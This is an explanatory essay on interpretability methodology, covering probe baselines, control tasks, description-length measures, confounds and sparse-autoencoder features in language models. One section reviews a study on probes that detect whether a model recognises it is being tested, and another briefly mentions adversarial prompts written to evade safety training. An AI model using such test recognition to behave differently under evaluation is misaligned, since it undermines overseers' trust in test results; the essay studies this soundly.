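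Finally, a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022), a linear probe on GPT-2 was 81.2% accurate at predicting whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Always guessing the more common answer was 78.3% accurate.

### Topics in scientific abstracts

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, tested whether hidden states can be separated by topic. They used abstracts from the preprint server arXiv in six fields: computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. Each field had between 14,560 and 20,000 abstracts, and the researchers removed those listed under more than one field. They ran the abstracts through 11 models and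 saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. They looked for flat boundaries in the full space instead of using two-dimensional plots, because such plots often distort high-dimensional geometry.

Six fields make 15 pairs. For each pair, Saglam and colleagues fitted a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. They made the penalty for errors so large that the SVM should accept an error only if no perfect boundary exists. A pair counted as linearly separable if the SVM made no errors. Results for seven of the models, each at its best layer, were:

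| Model | Numbers per hidden state | Average accuracy | Separable pairs out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 96.7% | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 98.2% | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 98.7% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 99.7% | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 99.8% | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 100% | 15 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 5,120 | 100% | 15 |

When only one pair failed, it was computer science and electrical engineering.

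These results are not an effect of dimension alone. The smallest pair has 31,324 abstracts, about six times the number of dimensions in the largest model, and at that ratio a random labelling is practically never separable. Saglam and colleagues also dropped economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because small sets are trivially separable in the larger models. (Strictly, Cover's theorem depends on the number of points in both groups together, so this was a cautious choice.)

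Saglam and colleagues describe no held-out abstracts for this test. The accuracies measure how well a boundary fits the abstracts used to find it, so comparisons between models are hard to interpret. Saglam and colleagues suggest that larger models separate more pairs because higher-dimensional spaces can better capture complex meanings. But a boundary for Mistral Small 3 also has 5,121 adjustable numbers, compared with 769 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 boundary misplaces about 3% of the abstracts, or roughly 1,000 per pair, and the Mistral boundary can fit many more such exceptions whether or not the larger model represents topics better. Measuring held-out accuracy or reducing all the models' states to the same number of dimensions would help to decide between these explanations.

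### What the words alone reveal

An abstract that contains "genome" is probably about biology, and a classifier can learn this without a language model. The natural baseline is to train the same kind of linear probe on each abstract's word counts, with the same split. Saglam and colleagues do not report this baseline. It would probably score well on pairs like physics and biology, which share little technical vocabulary.

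The comparison has to use held-out abstracts. A collection of 40,000 abstracts can easily contain more than 40,000 different words, so word counts would have more dimensions than there are abstracts and would probably be perfectly separable too.

Suppose a probe on word counts classifies 96% of 1,000 held-out abstracts correctly, and a probe on hidden states classifies 98% correctly. The hidden-state probe then makes 20 errors instead of 40. The claim that the model represents topics beyond their vocabulary would depend on a few dozen abstracts, which would be worth reading. They might include a statistics paper about gene data whose vocabulary suggests the wrong field.

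If both probes scored the same, the hidden-state result would still be informative about how the model stores information. The word counts cover the whole abstract, while the hidden-state probe uses the state of a single token, so the model must have gathered evidence about the topic from earlier words and stored it in a form that a linear classifier can read. The model could do this without representing anything more abstract than a tally of typical words.

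Saglam and colleagues tested the role of vocabulary another way, by masking growing proportions of the words that are rarest in general English and repeating the analysis on the final layers of Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but accuracy for other pairs stayed high up to 50–60%. They conclude that the models pick up topics from implicit cues, such as sentence structure, as well as from keywords. But they acknowledge that this masking misses words that are frequent in one field and absent from another. In an example abstract at the 10% threshold, the mask covers "Markovity" but leaves "reinforcement learning". Word counts from the masked abstracts would show how much the remaining vocabulary reveals about the topic.

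The same baseline is useful for the paper's other comparisons. Hidden states for exam-style questions were linearly separable by whether the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but a text search for the instruction would separate the prompts just as well. The paper also compares direct requests with adversarial ones, which are written to get around a model's safety training or to look like attempts to do so. The direct requests average 15 to 19 tokens and the adversarial ones 155 to 186, so counting tokens would distinguish most of them.

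Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared hidden states from multilingual BERT with a text-only baseline for grammatical labels in 11 languages. The baseline used fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. They measured how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained after a probe had seen its vector. For English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText (an 89% reduction) and to 0.23 with BERT (94%). BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the 11 languages. It did better in all 11 on grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, but by at most 12% of the original uncertainty.

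### Control tasks

A text-only baseline shows how much the input reveals, but not how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of GPT-2's attention layers.

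Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The control task keeps the hidden states and replaces the tags:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw a tag at random for each distinct word, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data.
3. Give this tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test sentences, whatever the context.
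4. Train a probe of the same design on the new tags and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

For example, the word "run" might get the tag for adjectives and keep it in every sentence. Because each word's tag is fixed, a probe can learn the tags from the training sentences and apply them to the test sentences. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on the test set, and the task would measure nothing. A word's control tag has no basis in English, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. The best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the others.

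Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on 39,832 sentences, using hidden states from ELMo's first layer. An MLP probe has one or more hidden layers between the state and the output, so it can learn curved boundaries.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
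| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real tags, all five probes are within 0.3 points of each other. On the control tags, the large MLPs get more than 92% right, while the linear probe gets 71%. Each ELMo state has 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights. The MLP with one large hidden layer has more than a million, enough to store tags for thousands of words. That MLP's 97.3% on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. This doesn't show that the MLP memorised the real tags, since selectivity measures what a probe could do with arbitrary labels.

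Smaller hidden layers and stronger weight penalties made probes more selective, as did using fewer training sentences for part-of-speech tagging. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it made little difference to the selectivity of MLPs on that task.

High selectivity and high accuracy can also conflict. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a more complex probe may be justified here,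 because the simpler one can't extract some information about sentence structure.

Claims about clusters of whole texts need a different control task. Each abstract in the topic study occurs only once, so nothing a probe memorised about one abstract would help it on the test set, and the random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs. arXiv divides its fields into subfields, such as machine learning within computer science, and a researcher could assign these subfields at random to two groups. If a probe can tell the groups apart on held-out abstracts nearly as well as it can tell computer science from physics, the division between the two fields is hardly more distinct in the hidden states than an arbitrary one. When a model writes out its reasoning in steps, the random labels can be assigned to step positions.

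### Untrained models

Another baseline replaces the trained model with one of the same design that has random weights. The researcher runs the same texts through it and trains the same probe. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Trained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 38.8% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 47.9% |

Always choosing the most common tag scored 12.6%. The random network learned nothing about English, but its states still differ from word to word, and a probe can use these differences to learn which tags go with which words.

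Hewitt and Liang found a much smaller gap for ELMo. Their linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy on the trained first layer and 96.3% on a baseline network, in which the layers that combine information across words were random. The baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so the gap reflects only what the model learned about context, whereas resetting all of GPT-2 removes everything it learned. Context adds little to part-of-speech tagging because most words have one usual tag. It matters more for identifying grammatical links between words, and there the gap was larger, with 89.7% for the trained layer and 79.9% for the baseline.

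Selectivity can differ even when accuracy is nearly the same. A probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on the tags, hardly better than one on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to recognise from second-layer states, so the probe must use other information to reach the same accuracy. By the same logic, one layer can have higher selectivity than another just because words are harder to recognise from its states, so selectivity does not directly measure how well a layer represents parts of speech.

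### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also reflects how much data or complexity a probe needs. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

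One version, the online code, works in blocks. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels. The sender uses its predictions to compress the next block, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. The total length is

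L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum runs over all labels after the first t₁, and each probability comes from a probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Suppose 1,000 labels of two kinds are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits, or one per label. After training on it, a probe for the real labels might give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in the second block, then 0.95 in the third. The second block then takes 400 × 0.152 = 61 bits and the third 500 × 0.074 = 37, for a total of 198. A probe for control labels might give the correct answer a probability of only 0.6 in the second block and reach 0.95 in the third, for a total of 100 + 295 + 37 = 432 bits. Both probes reach 0.95, but the control labels need more than twice as many bits because the probe took longer to learn them.

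Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a large two-layer MLP, the kind of probe that had low selectivity. The first number in each cell is for the real tags and the second is for the control tags. Sending the labels without compression would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
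| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

In the first layer, the accuracies for the real and control tags differ by less than six points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. For the plain word vectors, accuracy is higher on the control task, but the real tags still have the shorter code.

A second version sends the probe's weights along with the labels and counts the bits for both. It led to the same conclusions, with 85 and 470 kilobits for the first layer. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs and found that code lengths were stable where accuracy was not, so a researcher doesn't need to search for a selective probe first. The code length still needs a comparison with control labels or another baseline, because a figure such as 96 kilobits is hard to interpret by itself.

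### Can hidden states contain more than the text?

Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole approach. Let S be a text, R its hidden states and T the label. The mutual information I(T; S) is the number of bits by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the label. The model computes R from S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) can't be larger than I(T; S). If different texts always produce different hidden states, the text can be recovered from the states, so I(T; R) can't be smaller either, and the two are equal.

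The assumption about different texts is reasonable, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a version of it for GPT-type models. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well a text determines its label, which is a property of the language, not the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and hidden states that encode it. On this view, a researcher who wants to estimate the information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

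They also criticise control tasks. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag is the same in every context, so a lookup table is the best possible solution to the control task. They argue that choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The best reply is that information can be present without being easy to extract. For example, hidden states determine whether a prompt has an even number of letters, but a linear probe would probably predict this little better than chance. If a linear probe can predict the prompt's topic, later layers could use the topic after a single weighted sum. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a meaningful property and recommend that future work define it more precisely.

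In Pimentel and colleagues' own results for Basque, probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech when given BERT's states and 0.29 bits when given fastText vectors. In theory, BERT's states can't leave more uncertainty than fastText vectors, because they determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. Real probes always have limited data, so their scores depend on how easy the information is to extract.

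The objection does rule out describing a probe result as "the hidden states contain information about the topic." That statement is true of any property that the text determines, and it can be made without training a probe. A claim about the model should name the type of probe, the amount of training data and the baseline.

Instead of using control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep the real labels and replace the hidden states with fixed word vectors. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) weakens the criticism of control tasks by arguing, with a proof and experiments, that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. It recommends using a control of this kind rather than relying on a probe's error alone.

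### Random labels that depend on the model

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li and colleagues found evidence against this. They tested a method in which the language model predicts the label as its next token, without a separate classifier. GPT-2's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a prefix of artificial token vectors placed before the text. In the table, the control task assigns each distinct word a random tag, as in Hewitt and Liang's task.

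| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the trained model, the prefix method has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80, so it looks the most prone to learning the task by itself. But on the random model it hardly beats always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues resolved the contradiction by looking at the control tags on the random model. All three methods did much worse there than on the trained model, which shouldn't have happened if control accuracy depended only on the probe.

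GPT-2 can't contain the control tags, because the researchers drew them at random after its training. Its hidden states do contain the identity of the word, which is easier to recognise from trained states. The probe memorises which tag goes with each word, but it relies on the hidden states to identify the word. This fits Hewitt and Liang's own explanation of the difference between ELMo's layers, but it contradicts their claim that success on the control task comes from the probe alone.

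Selectivity is therefore most reliable for comparing probes on the same hidden states. It is unreliable when the method changes how the model processes the text, as a prefix does, or when the hidden states come from different models. In both cases, it helps to report results from a random model alongside the control task. On the random GPT-2, for example, the MLP probe got 47.89% of the real tags and 45.71% of the control tags right, so nearly all of its success could come from memorising words.

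### What a selective probe can still get wrong

A control task removes the connection between the labels and every real property of the texts at once, so high selectivity shows that the probe relies on some regularity, but that regularity may be a confound. In the topic study, for instance, mathematics abstracts average 161 tokens and abstracts in the other fields average 219 to 246, so a probe for mathematics could partly be detecting length.

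A probe can get excellent scores on information that the model never uses. The invented model with a topic marker would pass all of these tests. Its probe would fit random labels for individual questions poorly, the topic labels would have a very short code, and a copy of the model with random weights would have no marker. No probe can detect that the later layers don't use the marker, because a probe's input is only the hidden states, not the weights that process them.

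## Finding out which property separates the groups

Logic exam questions and science test questions call for different reasoning, but they also differ in vocabulary, length and layout. To find out which difference a probe uses, a researcher can subtract the unwanted ones from the hidden states or collect texts in which they aren't correlated with the label. Subtraction takes less work, but it can't show which difference the probe uses when an unwanted one coincides exactly with the label.

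### Three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that language models represent deduction, induction and abduction separately. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. For each type of reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues gave 250 questions from a different benchmark to the model Qwen3-14B.

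| Type | Benchmark | Answer options | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0: logic problems about a short passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge: science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI: which hypothesis best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

The hidden state of the last prompt token was saved at every layer. At layer 32 of 40, a UMAP plot showed three cleanly separated clusters, and a linear probe identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. The three groups therefore differ in the full hidden-state space, not just in the plot.

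Sahoo and colleagues argue that the groups differ in format rather than reasoning. When they subtracted format from the hidden states, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. The model's written reasoning matched the supposed reasoning type in only 42.5% of cases, and steering the model from one type towards another worked no better than steering it in random directions.

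The paper correctly argues that the probe's score of 100% is not evidence of separate reasoning types. A second probe, trained to name the benchmark, also scored 100%. Each reasoning type came from a single benchmark, so the two probes had the same task. But this overlap undermines the paper's conclusion that format explains everything.

### Why subtracting the benchmark also subtracts the label

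Sahoo and colleagues recorded each question's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They fitted a regression to predict the hidden state from these features, subtracted the predictions, and trained a new probe on what was left.

Including the benchmark in the regression guarantees a result near chance. A regression whose only input is the benchmark predicts the average hidden state for that benchmark. Subtracting this prediction gives all three benchmarks an average of zero. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, so subtracting the LogiQA average is the same as subtracting the deductive average. When equally large groups have the same average, the logistic regression that best fits the training data has weights of zero, so it gives each type a probability of one third.

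Subtracting each benchmark's average can remove the difference between reasoning types even if the model represents them. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 5 for deductive questions and 0 for abductive ones, plus 3 if the question comes from benchmark A instead of B. If all deductive questions come from A and all abductive ones from B, the values are 8 and 0. These are also the benchmark averages, so subtracting them leaves 0 for every question. If each benchmark contains both types in equal numbers, the values are 8 and 3 in A and 5 and 0 in B. Subtracting the averages of 5.5 and 2.5 leaves +2.5 for every deductive question and −2.5 for every abductive one, so a probe can still separate them perfectly.

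Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine signal, and suggest repeating it with only option count and response length. That narrower subtraction would have the same problem. Only αNLI has two options, so subtracting the effect of option count also removes the average difference between abductive questions and the rest. Response length is also a problem because the model writes the response after it computes the hidden state. If deduction takes more words to write out, subtracting the effect of length removes part of the effect of deduction.

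Regression works better when the label and the unwanted property overlap only partly. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. The researchers regressed five properties out of the probe's score (trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer is a number), then tested the remainder on held-out traces. Right and wrong answers can come from the same source, so the remainder can still predict correctness. The method removes only the properties a researcher lists, and a linear regression removes only their linear effects.

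Another option is to test the probe on texts in which the unwanted property is constant. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this with probes that detect whether a model answers correctly. If a question set mixes easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events, nearly all the correct answers concern the earlier events, so a probe for correctness could be detecting dates. The paper adds obscure questions about earlier events, which the model often answers incorrectly, and tests a probe only on questions about earlier events. It also compares probes with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject, length and keywords.

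Each of the three reasoning benchmarks covers only one reasoning type, so Sahoo and colleagues couldn't compare reasoning types within a benchmark. They could keep only the number of answer options constant. A probe still separated the two four-option benchmarks almost perfectly, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the separation. Vocabulary, subject matter and reasoning type all remain possible explanations.

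### Problems with the supporting evidence

The study's other results don't settle the question either, and one appears to be an error. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options identifies the reasoning type with 33.3% accuracy, but it should reach 66.7%. The 250 questions with two options are all abductive, so the classifier can get every one right. The 500 questions with four options are half deductive and half inductive, so it can get only 250 of those right, for a total of 500 out of 750. A classifier would score 33.3% if it gave the same answer to every question, as it would if the data listed the same number of options for all of them. The apparent error does not affect the subtraction result, because the benchmark already determines the number of options.

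The 42.5% agreement comes from comparing texts. Sahoo and colleagues wrote a short description of each reasoning type, converted the descriptions and the model's responses into vectors, and assigned each response to the most similar description. They take the low agreement as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But they also state that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. With 750 responses and a chance level of 33.3%, the standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 750), or 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance.

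The model does adapt by their own criterion, but that conclusion is also uncertain, since responses about science may resemble one description more than another because of their vocabulary. Low agreement could also mean that the method recognises reasoning types poorly. Testing it on texts whose reasoning type is known would show how high the agreement can get.

In the steering test, Sahoo and colleagues added a vector to the hidden states while the model ran. The vector pointed from one type's average state to another's. They tried it on up to 15 questions that the model had got wrong. The model answered 40.0% correctly with this vector, compared with an average of 31.7% with 20 random vectors of equal strength. Five of the random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one, so the p-value is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

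With 20 random directions, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction would have had to beat all 20 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If there were 15 questions, 40.0% is six correct answers, and the random average is just under five. If the random scores varied like independent guesses with that average, the best of the 20 would typically be eight. The chosen direction would then have needed about nine correct answers, so an experiment this small would miss most real effects.

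Using 99 random directions would allow p-values as low as 0.01, but only more questions would make the scores more precise. The score also counts wrong answers that became right, but a model could switch from deduction to abduction without answering more questions correctly.

### Crossing the properties

To separate reasoning type from format, a researcher needs a crossed design, in which each type occurs in each format. Devbunova (2026) used one in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* to study whether probes can detect when a model is being tested. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests, but the two also differ in format. Devbunova added user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and a conversational dataset as a stand-in for test questions in a casual format. The table shows how often two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified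 each kind of prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Source | Probe trained on the first two kinds | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User request, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Test, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The first probe clearly responds to format. Length can't explain its behaviour well, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two kinds of training prompt. Tone doesn't explain it either. When a language model rewrote user requests in an academic style but kept their free-form layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

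Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. But the probe saw all four kinds of prompt in training, and each kind of test prompt has its own source, so it could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and ShareGPT requests instead. In the same study, neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, which is some evidence for this explanation. However, many of these prompts are worded like user requests, so the model itself may not represent them as tests.

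Testing a probe on combinations that it has not seen makes this kind of memorising visible. Suppose a researcher writes deductive and abductive questions about law and medicine, with two or four answer options. There are eight combinations, and she uses four for training and four for the test:

| Subject | Options | Reasoning type in training | Reasoning type in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | Deductive | Abductive |
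| Law | 4 | Abductive | Deductive |
| Medicine | 2 | Abductive | Deductive |
| Medicine | 4 | Deductive | Abductive |

In the training data, half of the law questions are deductive, and so are half of the questions with two options. A probe that uses only the subject or only the number of options therefore gets about 50% right in both training and test. A probe that memorises combinations, such as "law with two options is deductive", gets 100% in training and 0% in the test. A probe that uses the reasoning type gets 100% in both. New questions from the four training combinations could not distinguish the last two probes, because both would get 100%.

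A low test score would not prove that the hidden states lack information about the reasoning type, since training may have favoured a feature that was easier to use. Using ten subjects instead of two would make combinations harder to memorise and let the researcher keep whole subjects for the test. The same people should write all the questions so that source doesn't become a confound again. To make a claim about truth, she would also need true and false statements, both with and without negation.

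Length and wording are easiest to control with matched pairs. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) contains 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems built from the same terms and sentence forms. An invented pair in this style would be:

- Deductive: All dogs bark. These animals are dogs. So these animals bark.
- Abductive: All dogs bark. These animals bark. So these animals are dogs.

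The two problems have the same length and almost the same words, but the final word still reveals the type. Adding problems with the reversed rule, "All animals that bark are dogs", fixes this, because under that rule "These animals bark, so these animals are dogs" is a deduction.

A text-only classifier, trained and tested on the same split, can show whether any such clues remain. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports this comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, with three labels per request. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a classifier based on word counts. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's score fell to 60.5% and the classifier's to 38.6%. Wording probably explains part of the probe's success on ordinary requests, but the probe can also get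 information from the hidden states that word counts miss.

### Accurate probes that respond to a second property

A probe can also respond to two properties at once, and its accuracy may not reveal this. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why with a simple formula. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Suppose a probe's score is

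s = T + 0.6N

Reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.6, and the others score 0 or 0.6. A boundary at 0.8 separates the two groups perfectly, but rewriting only the comments about food changes the score by 0.6.

Klein measures this problem as

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when only N changes / average difference in score between T = 1 and T = 0

In the example, it is 0.6/1 = 0.6. Klein trained 70 linear probe variants for each of four pairs of properties, using data in which T and N agreed in 90% of texts. The table gives the range of sensitivities among the probes whose ability to rank texts by T was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

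| Intended property | Second property | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

As a check, Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which changed the scores very little. When T and N were uncorrelated in the training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared.

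The results for product reviews suggest that the training data cause the problem. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in ordinary positive and negative reviews, while negation is much more common in negative ones. After training on the correlated data, the probes were still at least as sensitive to the first person as to negation. In the reasoning benchmarks, type and source match in every question, so a probe could rely on source even more easily, and none of the questions could reveal whether it does.

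A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing the probe that does best on texts in which T and N disagree. For service and food in Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. The sensitivity fell to 0.34 when the candidates included probes that first remove the directions associated with N.

The exact numbers depend on the quality of the edits. Two language models checked whether each edit changed only the intended property, and both accepted only 41% of the food edits. The method also tests only the second properties that a researcher thinks of.

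### "Reasoning" features that respond to phrases

Similar confounds affect claims about single directions in the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers often call a feature a reasoning feature if it is more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "let's", so the feature may be responding to those words rather than to reasoning.

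In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of text, for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. These figures are somewhat generous, because they include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Even so, for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and a dataset of maths solutions, 23 of the 100 features had effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and most other combinations had more.

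Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to the tokens. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to activate each feature with text that contained no reasoning, and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. They reported that none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

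The training method may favour such features. Training penalises an autoencoder for activating directions, and one direction is enough to represent a fixed phrase. The content of reasoning varies much more, so it might need many weakly active directions, which the penalty suppresses. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model.

These results are good evidence against calling the tested features "reasoning features". They are weaker evidence that the models don't represent reasoning at all, because that information could be spread over many features. The search for counterexamples ran for up to ten rounds per feature, so even a useful but imperfect feature might fail it. Running the same search on features whose meaning is well established would show how strict it is.

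Editing the texts can help show which property a cluster reflects. If adding "Let's break this down" to a plain text moves its hidden state into the "reasoning" cluster, or paraphrasing a real solution moves its hidden state out, the cluster probably reflects style.

### Maths solutions grouped by approach

Comparing activations with the text can also support a claim about the model. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, had eight models solve 3,800 problems from five collections. They ran each solution back through the model that wrote it and recorded three numbers for each component. Two measure the average size of the activations, and the third also reflects how sensitive the model's prediction error is to the component's weights. They used k-means to group the solutions by these numbers, separately for each model and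 collection, which produced 225 clusters. As a baseline, they grouped the same solutions by word frequencies.

Goudarzi and colleagues call a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its solutions have the same topic label, such as algebra or geometry. Of the clusters based on words, 81.8% were topic-pure, compared with 36.9% of those based on activations. The activation figure is inflated because the GSM8K collection has only one topic label, which makes all of its clusters topic-pure by definition. Without GSM8K, that figure drops to 22.0%. The activation clusters therefore don't just reproduce the word-based ones.

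Two language models each checked five typical solutions from every activation cluster for a shared approach. They found a specific one in 82.2% and 77.3% of the clusters, compared with 6.2% and 11.2% of random selections from other clusters. One cluster contained problems from geometry, algebra, number theory and precalculus, all solved by writing down equations and eliminating variables.

The judges did not rate the word-based clusters, so solutions in those clusters might also share approaches. The judges recognised the approaches by reading the solutions, so the text contains this information too. The comparison shows only that the activations group solutions differently from word frequencies.

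The recorded numbers measure the size of activations but not their direction, which may encode the topic. For example, linear probes on full hidden states separated the topics of scientific abstracts almost perfectly. The recorded numbers are therefore not enough to show that reasoning isn't organised by topic.

Goudarzi and colleagues also varied the approach separately from the problem. They asked each model to solve 50 problems using different approaches, and also gave it paraphrases of the original prompts. For 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, the different approaches fell into at least two clusters. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original prompt, compared with only 48% in Mistral 7B.

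These percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things. Each problem has 2.6 approach prompts on average, and the problem counts as shifted if any of them lands in a different cluster. In the smallest Qwen model, a paraphrase stays in the original cluster 72% of the time. If approach prompts behaved like paraphrases and moved independently, a problem with two of them would count as shifted 1 − 0.72² = 48% of the time, and a problem with three 63% of the time. Overall, about 57% of problems would count as shifted, close to the reported 64%. For Ministral 8B, the same calculation gives about 40%, compared with a reported 94%. The evidence that clusters follow the approach is therefore strong for Ministral 8B and weak for the smallest Qwen model.

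## Removing the information to see whether the output changes

No probe can show whether the model uses a property, so researchers have to intervene to find out. They can erase the property from the hidden states while the model runs, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with the original.

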